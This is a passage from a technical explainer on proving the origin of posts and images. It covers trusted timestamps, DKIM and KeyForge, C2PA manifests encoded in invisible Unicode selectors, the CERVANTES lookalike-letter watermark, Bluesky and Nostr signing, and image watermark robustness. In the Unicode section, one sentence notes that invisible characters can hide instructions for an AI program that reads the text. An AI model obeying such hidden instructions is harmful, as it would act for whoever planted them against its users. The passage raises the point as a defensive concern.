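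This is harder on a social network, which can change how it processes posts at any time. The safest option is probably to keep the exact signed text in a separate file that the reader's software can fetch. The software would check the signature against the file and then compare the file with the post on the screen, so a missing space would no longer look like a forgery.

### Getting the time from an outside party

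In the 2016 scheme, the user supplied the time. A signature over that time proves only what the user claimed, so the city could write a post in May and date it 3 March. A trusted timestamp exposes this kind of backdating. The usual procedure comes from Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *RFC 3161*, an internet standard that C2PA also uses:

1. The city's software hashes the signature of the post. It sends the result to a time-stamping authority, together with a large random number.
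2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length for its type, and otherwise does not examine it. It adds the time and a serial number, repeats the random number, and signs everything with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
3. The city's software checks the authority's signature and certificate, and makes sure that the answer contains the right hash and the right random number. The random number shows that the answer is fresh and not a recording of an old one.
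4. The software stores the timestamp with the post.

The authority never sees the post, and the timestamp does not name the person who asked for it.

Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, in *RFC 9921*, warn developers not to confuse sending a hash of the signature with sending a hash of the text. A timestamp on a text shows that the text existed at that time, but the signature may be much newer. Suppose a thief has a false announcement timestamped on Monday, which anyone can do. He steals the city's key on Tuesday, the city revokes it on Wednesday, and he signs the announcement on Thursday. A validator that takes Monday's timestamp as the time of signing will accept the announcement, because the key was still good on Monday. A timestamp on the signature could not be earlier than Thursday.

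Timestamping the signature also reveals less to the authority than timestamping the text. The authority could identify a short text by hashing guesses and comparing them with the hash it received, but it cannot guess the signature this way because only the city can produce it.

Like a dated record of a photograph, a timestamp shows only the latest time the post could have been created. If the post is dated 3 March and the timestamp 9 May, the reader cannot tell whether the city asked for the timestamp late or lied about the date.

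C2PA strongly recommends obtaining a timestamp when signing, along with a statement from the certificate's issuer that the certificate is still valid. Readers can then accept the signature without asking the issuer, even if the certificate later expires or the owner revokes it. Cameras and other devices that are offline can add a timestamp later. The Content Authenticity Initiative describes a separate C2PA trust list for time-stamping authorities.

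On social networks, timestamps also help because account names change hands. If the city gives up its handle and a stranger takes it over, the timestamps show which signed posts date from when the city held it. C2PA recommends timestamps for this purpose and also calls for platforms to revoke an account's certificate when its name changes.

### Deleted and disowned posts

Pitsilis and El-Hadedy wanted signatures to protect account owners from fakes and the public from account owners. If somebody posts an insult and deletes it, anyone who saved the words and the key-code can still prove that the post existed. Signatures would have helped with the supposed Aldrin tweet. Searches could not rule out that Aldrin had posted and deleted it, but if he had signed all his posts, anyone who claimed to have seen a deleted one could be expected to produce its signature.

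The owner can still try to deny a signed post by claiming that someone stole the key. A timestamp from well before the alleged theft makes that claim less believable. With SignTweet, the owner could also have blamed the operator, who held the private key, and nothing in the 2016 scheme counters that excuse.

A signature also doesn't prove that anyone published the post. A signed draft stolen from a press office looks just like a post that the office published and then deleted. Such a theft was unlikely with SignTweet, which signed and posted in one step, but it could happen to an organisation that signs its announcements in advance.

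Honest corrections are a problem too. Suppose the election office signs "Polls close at 8", notices that the right time is 9, deletes the post and publishes a new one. Copies of the old post still pass the check. The office can sign a correction that refers to the old post, but this helps only readers whose software looks for corrections.

### The argument over signed e-mail

E-mails can carry lasting proof of their origin that their authors never asked for. Under a standard called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sender's mail server signs each outgoing message, and the receiving server checks the signature using the public key in the sender's domain records. This is meant to stop spam and forged sender addresses. But the signature usually stays with the message, so anyone who steals a mailbox can later prove to others that its contents are genuine.

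*KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2019) describes the effect of this in the 2016 US election campaign, when WikiLeaks published messages stolen from the Democratic National Committee and other political operatives. Outsiders could verify messages using signatures from Google's mail server, which in some cases contradicted denials by party officials. Specter and colleagues take no position on whether the leaks were good, but they object that the proof makes stolen mail more valuable to blackmailers and easier to sell, and that it came about as a side effect of a defence against spam.

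Journalists can use the same proof. *How Bloomberg News Vetted the Epstein Emails* (Bloomberg News, 2025) describes how Bloomberg tested thousands of messages to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Cryptographic checks, together with other methods, strongly authenticated some of them, and Bloomberg found no meaningful evidence of fakery. Without signatures, reporters would have had to rely more on metadata and outside sources, and people named in the messages could have dismissed them more easily. Signatures can also protect the victims of a leak, because thieves sometimes mix forged messages with real ones.

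Mail servers need proof of a message's origin only until the message arrives. Specter and colleagues therefore propose signatures that stop working as proof after a set delay. The sender's server then publishes the information needed to forge its old signatures. Anyone can now produce a validly signed message with an old date, so a thief who later breaks into a mailbox can't use the signatures to prove that the old emails are genuine.

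A provider could try to do this by replacing its keys often and publishing the old private ones. The programmer diziet (2023), in *DKIM*, released a tool for mail administrators that does so. Specter and colleagues consider very frequent replacement impractical for most providers, because a mistake can stop an organisation's mail and other servers may go on using outdated copies of the public key. Their system, KeyForge, keeps one public key in place for a long time while the private keys beneath it change quickly. The working version also needed 42% less bandwidth per message than 2048-bit RSA. Replacing keys without publishing the old private ones would achieve little, since other people save the public ones. *The DKIM Public Key Archive* describes a collection of about a million public keys, which can be used to verify old leaks.

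KeyForge also deals with thieves who watch a mailbox continuously and could publish messages before the delay is over. Anyone with access to a mailbox can ask another server to sign an invented message, provided it goes only to that mailbox. The thief could therefore have invented any message he publishes, so the signature on it is not convincing even on the first day.

For private mail, the case for expiry seems stronger to the extent that users never chose to sign anything, though expiry gives up some of the evidence that Bloomberg used. But people who post on social media want strangers to be able to check their posts, sometimes years later. The Aldrin screenshot is dated 2014 and was still circulating in 2024. If Aldrin had signed his tweets with a key that he later published, a forger could have given the false confession a valid signature dated 2014.

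Making signatures expire by publishing the key would give the author of a public post little protection. Anyone who sees the post while the key is still secret can have its signature timestamped, which proves even after the key is published that the signature was made earlier. An e-mail thief can do this only with messages he obtains before the key is published, whereas a public post is available to everyone from the start. Expiring signatures could be useful for messages to a small circle, which are more like e-mail.

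A person who signs a public post should expect the proof to last, even if they delete the post. Ministries and news agencies can usually accept this. Private users may want to sign only some of their posts, but they can't if the platform signs everything automatically, as Bluesky does.

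## Carrying a signature with the text

An image file has room for a signature beside the picture, but a post's text is only a string of characters, and someone who copies it into another app copies nothing else. A method from C2PA therefore hides the signature among the characters. A system that researchers in Parma and Bologna built for news articles keeps the signature in a public record and puts a short mark in the text that leads to it. The social networks Bluesky and Nostr store the posts themselves in signed form.

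### A manifest in invisible characters

Unicode includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which change how the character before them looks. One, for example, turns a plain black heart into a red emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA can write a manifest as a row of selectors, one for each byte.

According to Encypher, the company that wrote this part of the C2PA standard and sells services around it, an invisible character after the last visible one marks the start of the hidden data. A short header beginning with the letters C2PATXT follows, then the manifest, and both are also invisible to the reader. Computers store a capital C as the number 67, and the selectors are counted from 0, so the C becomes the 68th selector.

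To check the post, a validator turns the selectors back into bytes and removes them from the text. According to *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of a software library for the method, the validator then converts the remaining text to a standard Unicode form and compares its hash with the one in the manifest. Because of this conversion, the hashes still match if an app has stored accents differently, but removing a space or shortening a link breaks the match.

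Invisible characters take up storage like any others. In UTF-8, the usual way to store text, 16 of the selectors need three bytes each and the other 240 need four. For a manifest of 10,000 bytes in which all values are equally common, the sum looks like this:

| Selectors | Number in the text | Bytes for each | Total bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 short ones | 625 | 3 | 1,875 |
| The 240 long ones | 9,375 | 4 | 37,500 |
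| All | 10,000 | | 39,375 |

The manifest grows to almost four times its original size, about 39 kilobytes. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, 2024) gives the limit for a Bluesky post as 300 characters, so the manifest alone would fill 33 posts, or 36 with a limit of 280 characters. Some software counts a letter and the invisible characters attached to it as one character, so the manifest might fit within the limit, but the platform would then have to store 39 kilobytes for a one-line post. A bare Ed25519 signature would need only 64 selectors, but a validator also needs the certificate and the statements that the signature covers.

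Quoting also prevents verification. The manifest sits at the end of the text, so a quotation from the middle doesn't include it. A quotation of the last sentence does include it, but the hash doesn't match because the rest of the text is missing. If someone pastes two signed texts into one message, the validator finds two manifests and reports an error.

C2PA's specification reserves invisible characters for cases where no other way of embedding a manifest is feasible. On a web page, the manifest or a link to it can go in the page's header, and in source code it can go in a comment. C2PA also allows publishers to keep manifests in an online repository, apart from the text, which is the better choice for a short post. Invisible characters make the most sense for a long plain text, such as a press release, that people copy whole from one program to another.

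### The objection from Unicode

Constable and Hadley (2026), who both work on the Unicode Standard, objected to the method in January. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, they told the committee that maintains the standard that C2PA was using valid characters in a way the standard does not allow. A variation selector belongs directly after the character it modifies, and only the pairs on a few published lists are valid (Unicode Consortium, *Variation Sequences*), so thousands of selectors in a row modify nothing.

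Constable and Hadley conceded that the relevant part of the standard did not explicitly mention conformance, so C2PA's designers could easily have missed the rule. The committee usually argues that invisible control characters disrupt searching and text shaping, the process that joins and positions letters in scripts such as Arabic. Constable and Hadley conceded that this argument was probably not an adequate reply. C2PA recommends placing the manifest where it is unlikely to disturb either process. They thought European rules on labelling AI-generated content might have made C2PA hurry, though whether those rules cover plain text is a separate question.

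The committee discussed fragility, security and conformance at length on 21 January, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026). It recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and asked for clearer wording on the misuse of selectors.

In the first draft of that wording, *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed that apps should display every misplaced selector as a missing character, usually an empty box. They gave security as the reason, since invisible characters can hide information from users, including instructions for an AI program that reads the text. Under their definition, even the first selector of a C2PA manifest is misplaced, because the invisible character before it is not one that a selector can modify. An app that followed the draft literally would show about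 10,000 boxes after a post with a 10,000-byte manifest.

In April the committee adopted formal definitions and new security guidance from a revised version of the proposal. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026) record that stronger drafts had earlier failed to win agreement because of awkward special cases, and that Davis still wanted firmer language. Constable thought the danger of stray invisible characters was important but separate from the misunderstanding over metadata. In its notes to *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, a test version of the release planned for September 2026, the Consortium acknowledged that the older wording had not been completely clear and asked reviewers to check the new text.

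C2PA kept the method in version 2.4 of its standard, which followed the version Constable and Hadley had criticised. The Unicode Consortium cannot enforce its rules, so the dispute will probably matter only if the makers of apps and operating systems act on it. If their software shows the selectors as boxes, publishers will stop using them, and if it deletes the selectors, the manifest is lost.

### News text with lookalike letters

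Newspapers need a method that works on short quotations. *Ensuring News Integrity against Online Information Disorder through Text Watermarking and Blockchain* (Bertini, Benetton and Montesi, 2025) presents one called CERVANTES, which repeats a short mark every few dozen words throughout an article so that an excerpt of reasonable length contains at least one complete copy.

The software stores the mark's bits by swapping characters for lookalikes. Unicode has a separate character for the small Roman numeral one hundred, which looks like the letter c. The software replaces a c with the numeral if the next bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0. The letters i, l, d and v and nine other characters work the same way. Each space can store three bits, because the software chooses among eight kinds of space.

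The words "ice cold" can therefore hold eight bits. To store 10110010, the software swaps the i, keeps the first c, uses a narrow space that stands for 110, keeps the second c, swaps the l and keeps the d. An invisible character shows where each copy of the mark starts and ends.

The mark contains a number for the author, a number for the document and a seal that the software computes from the document's details and the author's secret password. A separate file holds everything else, including the time, the article's web address and a hash of each marked passage. The publisher stores this file on IPFS, a file-sharing network that uses a file's hash as its address. The publisher then records the address on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can change an old entry without being noticed. The prototype used test versions of the Ethereum blockchain.

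Readers need a browser extension, which looks for marks on the page, fetches the matching file and compares the hashes. It labels each paragraph "valid" if the paragraph matches the record, "unknown" if the mark is incomplete, and "invalid" if the mark is missing or has no entry on the blockchain. A reader who sees a politician quoted in a single sentence can get to the full article if the quotation is long enough.

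A blockchain protects an entry from later changes but does not check who made it. Bertini and colleagues acknowledge that the extension would accept false entries as genuine, and they leave checking authors' identities to future work. If each newspaper signed its files with a key that readers could trace to the newspaper, for instance through the IPTC's list of publishers, readers could spot a forger's entry. The blockchain would then mainly show when the newspaper registered the article.

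### What the tests of CERVANTES found

Bertini and colleagues first tested the mark on 1,000 New York Times articles. After deleting, inserting or replacing 10% of an article, they could still recover the mark in 96% to 98% of cases. When they copied only a small part of an article, down to 5% of its length, they recovered it in 99.9% of cases. They did not test retyping, which removes the mark completely.

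All twelve services tested, including Facebook, X, Bluesky, Reddit and WhatsApp, kept the lookalike letters in marked text. X, LinkedIn, Discord and WordPress rejected one of the eight kinds of space, but the remaining seven are enough to encode two bits per space. Facebook, Quora and Telegram supported none of the unusual spaces.

Bertini and colleagues say one mark needs between 46 and 101 characters of text. By the letter frequencies in their paper, 101 characters of ordinary English can hold roughly 70 bits, about 50 of them in the spaces. Without the spaces, an excerpt on Facebook would have to be three to four times as long to carry a mark. An article marked for the newspaper's own website would presumably also lose part of its mark when a reader pasted it into Facebook.

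A separate experiment tested whether the extension helps people. Twenty participants read ten news articles, five of which the researchers had altered slightly to reverse their meaning. One group could use the extension and the other could not. The published percentages fit groups of eleven and nine people, which gives the following counts:

| | Without the extension | With the extension |
|---|---|---|
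| Genuine articles judged reliable | 35 of 45 (78%) | 45 of 55 (82%) |
| Altered articles judged unreliable | 14 of 45 (31%) | 36 of 55 (65%) |
| Altered paragraphs correctly identified | 20% | 62% |

The gain in spotting altered articles is large, and it would probably have been larger if everyone had used the extension. It was optional, and participants used it in 68% of cases. But with only twenty people, two or three unusually careful readers in one group could account for much of the difference. Bertini and colleagues say that a statistically sound result would take several thousand participants, and they treat the experiment as a source of impressions.

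The experiment had limits besides its small size. The participants knew that some articles might be unreliable and had been asked to look for altered paragraphs, which people scrolling through a feed rarely do. The experiment did not measure how many readers would install the extension, or whether they would wrongly distrust an honest quotation that somebody had retyped. It also did not test whether a false entry on the blockchain would deceive the participants.

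The lookalikes can also interfere with searches. A search for "civil" may miss the word if some of its letters are really Roman numerals. Software that converts them to plain letters, as many search tools do, would find the word but destroy the mark. CERVANTES is therefore best suited to publishers whose articles people quote by copying and pasting. It works only in languages that use the Latin alphabet.

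### Bluesky signs the whole account

A network that stores signed posts and lets anyone fetch them doesn't need to hide anything in the text. Each Bluesky account has a repository, a public store containing a record of every post, like and follow its user has made. Pictures stay outside the repository, but a post's record contains the hash of each picture.

The hosting server arranges an account's records in a hash tree, in which every node is a short list containing the hashes of some records and of the nodes below. Changing one letter of a post changes its hash and the hashes of all the nodes above it, up to the root. The server signs only a small record called a commit, rather than each post separately. The commit contains the hash of the root, the account's permanent identifier and a revision number derived from the time.

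Holmgren and Newbold (2026), in *Authenticated Transfer*, a draft internet standard written at Bluesky, give an example with nine records, A to I. To prove that post G belongs to the account, the server sends G, the three nodes above it and the commit. The reader's software then follows this proof chain:

1. It hashes G and finds the result in the bottom node, which lists F, G and H.
2. It hashes the bottom node and finds the result in the middle node, which also lists E and I.
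3. It hashes the middle node and finds the result in the top node, which also lists D.
4. It hashes the top node and compares the result with the root hash in the commit.
5. It looks up the account's public key and checks the signature on the commit.

The reader doesn't need the text of the other eight records. Bluesky's trees have about four branches at each node, so the proof for one post among a million passes through only about ten nodes.

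One signature thus covers the account, the words and the pictures, so nobody can mix parts of two posts. The times are less reliable. Software should ignore a commit dated in the future, but AT Protocol's *Repository* warns developers not to rely on the times in the names of records. Proving a post's date still requires a trusted timestamp.

When a user deletes a post, the server removes the record, recalculates the tree and signs the new root, leaving no trace of the post in the repository. The tree can prove that a record is absent now, as Kleppmann and colleagues point out, but it cannot show whether the record was ever there. Someone who sees a screenshot of a supposed Bluesky post and cannot find it in the repository is in the same position as the fact-checkers who searched for the Aldrin tweet.

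Bluesky broadcasts every change to a repository together with its proof chain, so anyone who saved the chain before a post was deleted can still prove that the post existed. Many organisations can afford to do this. In July 2024, when Bluesky had 6 million users, the operator that Kleppmann and colleagues use as an example paid 153 dollars a month for a server that kept a live copy of all repositories.

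A saved proof can become hard to check if the account changes its signing key. Neither the commit nor the signature identifies the key the server used, and the account's identity document lists only the current one. An honest proof from before the change will then fail the check, just as a forgery would. Posts still in the repository can be checked, because the server has to sign a new commit whenever the key changes. The problem affects only old versions and deleted posts, which people are most likely to argue about.

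For an account in the PLC directory, a checker could search the directory's history for the earlier key. But if the account changed its key because the old one was stolen, the thief can still use it to sign a backdated commit. Archivists who want their copies to count as evidence should therefore save the public key with each proof and have the commit's signature timestamped.

### Nostr signs each post

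Nostr is an open protocol for social networking in which users publish through independent servers called relays. Each user has a key pair instead of a conventional account, and the public key serves as the user's permanent name.

The user's app signs every post. It arranges the public key, the time, the type of post, any tags and the text in a fixed order, hashes them with SHA-256 and signs the hash. A reply has a tag that identifies the post it answers. The post includes the public key and the 64-byte signature, so anyone with a complete copy can check the signature without contacting a server, even after every relay has deleted the post.

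The operator of a Nostr relay therefore cannot post in a user's name, unlike the operator of a Bluesky hosting server. But Nostr users have to look after their own keys, and the basic protocol offers no way to replace a stolen one. The software treats a user who switches to a new key as a new person, so the user has to persuade followers to switch too. Meanwhile, the thief can keep signing posts under the old name and give them any date.

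Old signatures do not become ambiguous on Nostr, because every post includes its author's public key. Deletion is weaker than on Bluesky, because relays may ignore a user's signed request to delete a post. Pictures also have less protection. A Nostr post usually contains only a web link to the picture, so whoever runs the website hosting it can replace the picture without breaking the signature, unless the user's app added a hash of the picture.

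Bluesky's arrangement is more practical for most people, because they never have to think about keys and can recover from a theft. Nostr suits a user who distrusts every operator and can keep a key safe. On both networks, a stranger still needs an outside link, such as a domain name, to learn which person or organisation the key belongs to.

### What is left in a screenshot

A screenshot of a text contains no proof that software could read, whichever method the author used. C2PA's selectors are invisible, so a screenshot doesn't capture them. In a screenshot of an article marked by CERVANTES, the Roman numeral looks like a c, and text-recognition software will normally read it as the letter. The unusual spaces may look slightly wider or narrower, but the browser extension can't detect them in an image because it reads characters, not pixels. A screenshot from Bluesky or Nostr shows the post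 without its proof chain or signature.

A picture of a post shows a name and some words, which a reader can look up. If the post is still on the network, software can fetch the signed original and compare it with the picture.

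## Carrying proof of origin in the image

Signed metadata has room for a full record of an image's origin but gets lost in a screenshot. A watermark can survive the screenshot, though it usually holds a few hundred bits at most. C2PA's standard lets publishers combine the two, so that a reader who finds the picture without its metadata can use the watermark to look up the signed record in an online store.

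### Building a manifest

Suppose the city from the earlier examples publishes its photograph of the flooded harbour bridge with a C2PA manifest. The current version of the standard, 2.5, appeared in October 2026. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a manifest consists of assertions, which are single statements about the file, a claim that lists them, and a signature over the claim. For the city's photograph it might look like this:

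| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Actions assertion | A camera created the picture on 3 March 2026 |
| Thumbnail assertion | A small copy of the picture |
| Hard-binding assertion | The SHA-256 hash of the file, leaving out the manifest itself |
| Claim | The name of the signing software and a hash of each assertion |
| Claim signature | A signature over the claim, with the signer's certificate |

The software in the camera builds the manifest in this order:

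1. It writes the statements about the picture and makes the thumbnail.
2. It reserves a gap in the file for the manifest and hashes everything outside the gap. The hard-binding assertion records this hash and the position and length of the gap.
3. It hashes each assertion and lists the hashes in the claim.
4. It signs the claim and, if it is online, gets a trusted timestamp.
5. It writes the finished manifest into the gap.

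The hash has to leave a gap for the manifest because the manifest contains the hash. If the hash covered the manifest, writing the hash into the file would change the file and make the hash wrong. Suppose the photograph takes up 3,000,000 bytes and the manifest 20,000, and the manifest starts after the first 20 bytes. The software hashes the first 20 bytes and the last 2,999,980, and skips the 20,000 in between. It has to choose the size of the gap before the manifest is finished, so it makes the gap slightly too long and fills the leftover space with padding.

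A validator works in reverse, checking the signature on the claim, then the hash of each assertion, then the hash of the file. If a forger swaps the flood picture for another, the file's hash no longer matches the hard-binding assertion. If he writes the new hash into the assertion, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If he then corrects the claim, the signature fails, and he would need the private key to make a valid one.

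The signer can also leave other parts of the file out of the hash, for example so that a later program can add ordinary metadata. Nothing protects these bytes, so an attacker can exploit them. The signer can also include assertions that came from somebody else. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* lists these gathered assertions separately from those the signer created, so a reader's software can tell whether a location, for example, came from the signer.

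C2PA assembled most of this from existing parts. The certificates are the same type that websites use, and the data format and its container are also published standards. C2PA (2025) says it did this to make adoption easier, since companies can build on software they already have. Video needs a different kind of hard binding if viewers are to check it while it is still downloading. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024) explains that C2PA has one binding for video files that software checks as a whole and another for those it checks piece by piece.

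### What happens after an edit

The city's press officer now crops the photograph in an editing program. The program cannot update the camera's manifest because it doesn't have the camera's key. It checks that manifest and adds a second one, signed with the program's own key. The second manifest lists the camera's picture as an ingredient and records the result of the check, the crop and a hash of the new file. Another edit would add a third manifest, and a montage of several photographs would have several ingredients, each with its own history.

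Only the newest manifest has a hash that matches the file. A validator can still check the camera's signature on the old claim, but not the old hash, because the file no longer contains the original picture. C2PA therefore has the editing program validate each ingredient when adding it, and the reader has to rely on the program's signed report. A malicious program could replace the flood with something else and still list the camera's genuine picture as its ingredient. The thumbnail in the camera's manifest would probably reveal this, but it may be too small to show a changed number plate or a missing face.

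The history can also have gaps. If the press officer crops the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the old hash no longer matches the picture and nothing records the crop. If a C2PA program later opens the picture and signs a new manifest, C2PA treats the new signer as implicitly vouching for the crop.

Software can also add a manifest without changing the picture, for instance to supply a missing timestamp or to remove a detail such as the photographer's name. The signed claim contains only the hash of each assertion, so its signature remains valid after the assertion itself is deleted.

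### Hiding one bit in many pixels

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) points out that a hard binding fails if even one bit changes. A watermark, however, has to remain readable when a platform recompresses the picture, so it spreads each bit over many pixels.

In the simplest method, the marking software and the detector share a secret list of plus and minus signs, one for each pixel. To hide a 1, the software makes the plus pixels slightly brighter and the minus pixels slightly darker. To hide a 0, it does the opposite. The detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by its sign and averages the results. It reads a positive average as 1 and a negative average as 0. The table shows this for eight grey pixels and a change of three brightness levels.

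| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sign | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | − | |
| Original | 100 | 101 | 102 | 101 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 101 | −0.25 |
| With a hidden 1 | 103 | 98 | 105 | 98 | 97 | 102 | 103 | 98 | 2.75 |
| With a hidden 0 | 97 | 104 | 99 | 104 | 103 | 96 | 97 | 104 | −3.25 |

Eight pixels are enough here because the patch is almost uniform. In most pictures the brightness varies far more than the mark does, and the detector needs many pixels before the picture's own contribution averages out. If a is the strength of the mark, N the number of pixels for each bit and σ the typical variation in brightness, the reliability depends on

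a × √N / σ

If the variation is 50 levels and the mark is one level, the result with 10,000 pixels for each bit is 2, and the detector gets about 2.3% of the bits wrong. With 40,000 pixels the result is 4, and the detector gets about 3 bits in 100,000 wrong. At 40,000 pixels per bit, a photograph of 12 million pixels has room for 300 bits.

The formula also shows that improving payload, invisibility or robustness usually worsens the other two. If the mark changes pixels by two levels instead of one, each bit needs only a quarter of the pixels, so the same photograph holds 1,200 bits, but the mark is easier to see. If the mark stays at one level and the photograph still has to hold 1,200 bits, each bit gets 10,000 pixels and the error rate goes back up to 2.3%.

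JPEG compression discards very fine detail first, so it would soon erase a pattern that changes from one pixel to the next. Many methods therefore spread the bits over frequency coefficients, the numbers that describe how strongly the picture contains waves of different widths. The detector works as before, with coefficients in place of pixels. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) credit Cox and colleagues with placing the mark in the coefficients that matter most to how the picture looks, so that removing it spoils the picture.

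Kazempourradi and colleagues tested two open methods of this kind after ordinary JPEG compression. One got 52% of the bits right, when guessing would get 50%. The other, which uses an additional mathematical step, got 97% right. Cropping is also a problem, because the remaining pixels no longer line up with the list of signs unless the detector can calculate how they have moved.

### Trained encoders and decoders

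Most current watermarks come from a pair of neural networks. An encoder adds the mark and a decoder reads it, and developers train the two together on many pictures:

1. The encoder takes a picture and a random string of bits, and produces a slightly altered picture.
2. Other software damages the altered picture, for example by compressing, blurring or cropping it.
3. The decoder estimates each bit from the damaged copy.
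4. The training program counts the wrong bits, measures how much the encoder changed the picture, and adjusts both networks to reduce the two.

The pattern comes from training, so the choice of damage in step 2 matters a great deal. The decoder can cope with a crop, for example, if the training included crops. Some kinds of damage, such as JPEG compression, are hard to include. JPEG rounds numbers, and the training program cannot calculate how a small adjustment to the encoder would affect the rounded result. One method, MBRS, gets around this by mixing real JPEG compression with a simulated version that allows the calculation.

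Visibility in step 4 is also hard to measure. A program can add up the differences between pixels, but people notice a faint blotch in a clear sky more readily than a stronger change in gravel. *Pixel Seal* (2025), from Meta, replaces the pixel-by-pixel measure with a second network that learns to distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones, and trains the encoder against it. It trains for robustness and invisibility in separate stages, and at high resolution it weakens the mark where people would be most likely to see it.

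Some AI image generators add the watermark while creating the picture, so a city can't use this method on a photograph it already has. Google's SynthID-Image marks finished images, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026). *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the system's use on all of Google's AI-generated images.

### How well current watermarks work

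Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 25 configurations of openly available image-watermarking methods, so they did not test SynthID-Image. They marked 85 images, applied 14 ordinary changes to each and tried to read the marks. The table shows results for the default settings after JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting on sharing sites. The third column gives the typical change to a pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, calculated from the published image quality.

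| Method | Bits | Change to a pixel | Bits read correctly | Pictures with every bit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark Anything (Meta) | 32 | 1.4 | 99.4% | 91.8% |
| TrustMark-Q (Adobe) | 100, of which 61 are usable | 2.0 | 99.9% | 100% after error correction |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 100 | 0.8 | 91.9% | 0% |
| Pixel Seal (Meta) | 256 | 1.3 | 99.8% | 76.5% |
| Video Seal (Meta) | 256 | 1.5 | 99.7% | 65.9% |
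| ChunkySeal (Meta) | 1,024 | 1.5 | 93.4% | 3.5% |

A decoder can read nearly every bit correctly and still make errors in many pictures. Pixel Seal gets only two bits in a thousand wrong on average, but each picture carries 256 bits, so nearly a quarter of the pictures contain at least one error. TrustMark uses four of its 100 bits for a version number and 35 for error correction, which avoids this problem by letting the decoder repair a few wrong bits. *TrustMark* (2023) described this trade of payload for reliability but reported its results without error correction.

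InvisMark makes the faintest change in the table and did worst at recovering the complete number. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024) had reported better results in *InvisMark*, with a bit accuracy of over 97% across various changes to the image, and also described a 256-bit version. They designed the method for high-resolution AI images, so the test images may explain part of the difference. Kazempourradi and colleagues included 24 small images, on which InvisMark read only 87.3% of the bits correctly. Most of the trained methods did worst on these images, which have fewer pixels for each bit.

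The developers of these methods did not all use the same images, strengths or measures in their papers, so a benchmark by outsiders is the better guide for choosing between them. Kazempourradi and colleagues work for Original Pictures Technologies, a company in the same business, but they tested other people's methods on public images.

The effect of strength is clearest with Pixel Seal. At half the default strength, only 2.4% of the pictures still had every watermark bit correct after compression, against 76.5% at the default. Doubling the default strength raised the figure only to 87.1% and roughly doubled the change to each pixel. In tests on video, however, the strongest setting of Video Seal was less reliable than a much weaker one, because compression damaged the heavy pattern and the decoder's training had not included one like it.

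The methods differed more under cropping than under compression. When only the middle quarter of a picture was left, TrustMark and Video Seal did no better than guessing. Pixel Seal, at slightly below its default strength, still read 83% of the bits correctly, and Watermark Anything read 96%. Watermark Anything looks for the mark in each part of the picture separately, but it carries only 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion different numbers. A city that expects people to cut up its pictures might still prefer it to TrustMark. These tests cover accidental damage, which is easier to withstand than a deliberate attempt to remove the watermark.

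### Too little room for a signature

Pitsilis and El-Hadedy wanted to hide the signature itself in the picture. Even an Ed25519 signature, which is short, would need 512 bits (64 bytes). That is twice the payload of Pixel Seal and more than eight times the usable payload of TrustMark.

Error correction increases the number of bits the watermark must carry, and it is necessary because a signature with even one wrong bit fails verification. TrustMark uses 100 bits to deliver 61 bits of data. At the same ratio, a 512-bit signature would need about 840 bits. ChunkySeal can carry that many, but 6.6% of its bits are wrong after JPEG compression, and TrustMark's error correction can repair only about 5%. A designer would have to add more redundancy or make the watermark stronger.

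The mark usually contains only an identifier, a number that points to a manifest in an online store. TrustMark's 61 bits allow about 2.3 quintillion identifiers. Even a perfectly readable signature in the mark would be of little use by itself, because it couldn't cover the marked file and the reader would still need the certificate.

### False matches in a large store

A decoder produces bits even from a picture without a watermark. The bits are then meaningless, and the simplest assumption is that each has an even chance of being 0 or 1, like a coin toss. Suppose the identifier has 100 bits and the software accepts a match if at least 80 agree, which allows for up to 20 errors. An unmarked picture will agree with a given identifier in about 50 places. The chance that it agrees in 80 or more is

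P = [C(100, 80) + C(100, 81) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

where C(100, 80) is the number of ways to choose 80 places out of 100. This is 5.6 in 10 billion. The rule is very safe if someone says that a picture comes from the city's post of 3 March and the software compares it with that post's identifier alone.

The probability P that an unmarked picture matches a given identifier by accident is too high for a search of a large store. If the store holds a billion identifiers, the chance that the picture matches none of them is (1 − P)^1,000,000,000, or about 0.57. So about 43% of unmarked pictures would match at least one identifier, and a reader who looked up an ordinary holiday photograph could be shown a stranger's manifest.

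A stricter rule solves this at the price of missing more damaged marks:

| Matching bits required | Chance of a false match with one identifier | Unmarked pictures with a false match among a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | Practically all, with about 830 false matches each |
| 80 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 43% |
| 85 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 in 4,100 |
| 90 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 in 65 million |

Kazempourradi and colleagues required 74 matching bits for 100-bit marks, but they were checking for only one expected identifier. TrustMark could easily meet a stricter requirement of 90 after ordinary compression. InvisMark would fail more often because it has about eight wrong bits in an average picture.

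With a longer identifier, a system can search a large store and still tolerate many errors. If identifiers have 256 bits and a match requires at least 192 of them (75%) to agree, up to 64 bits can be wrong. Even with a billion identifiers in the store, only about one unmarked picture in four million would falsely match any of them.

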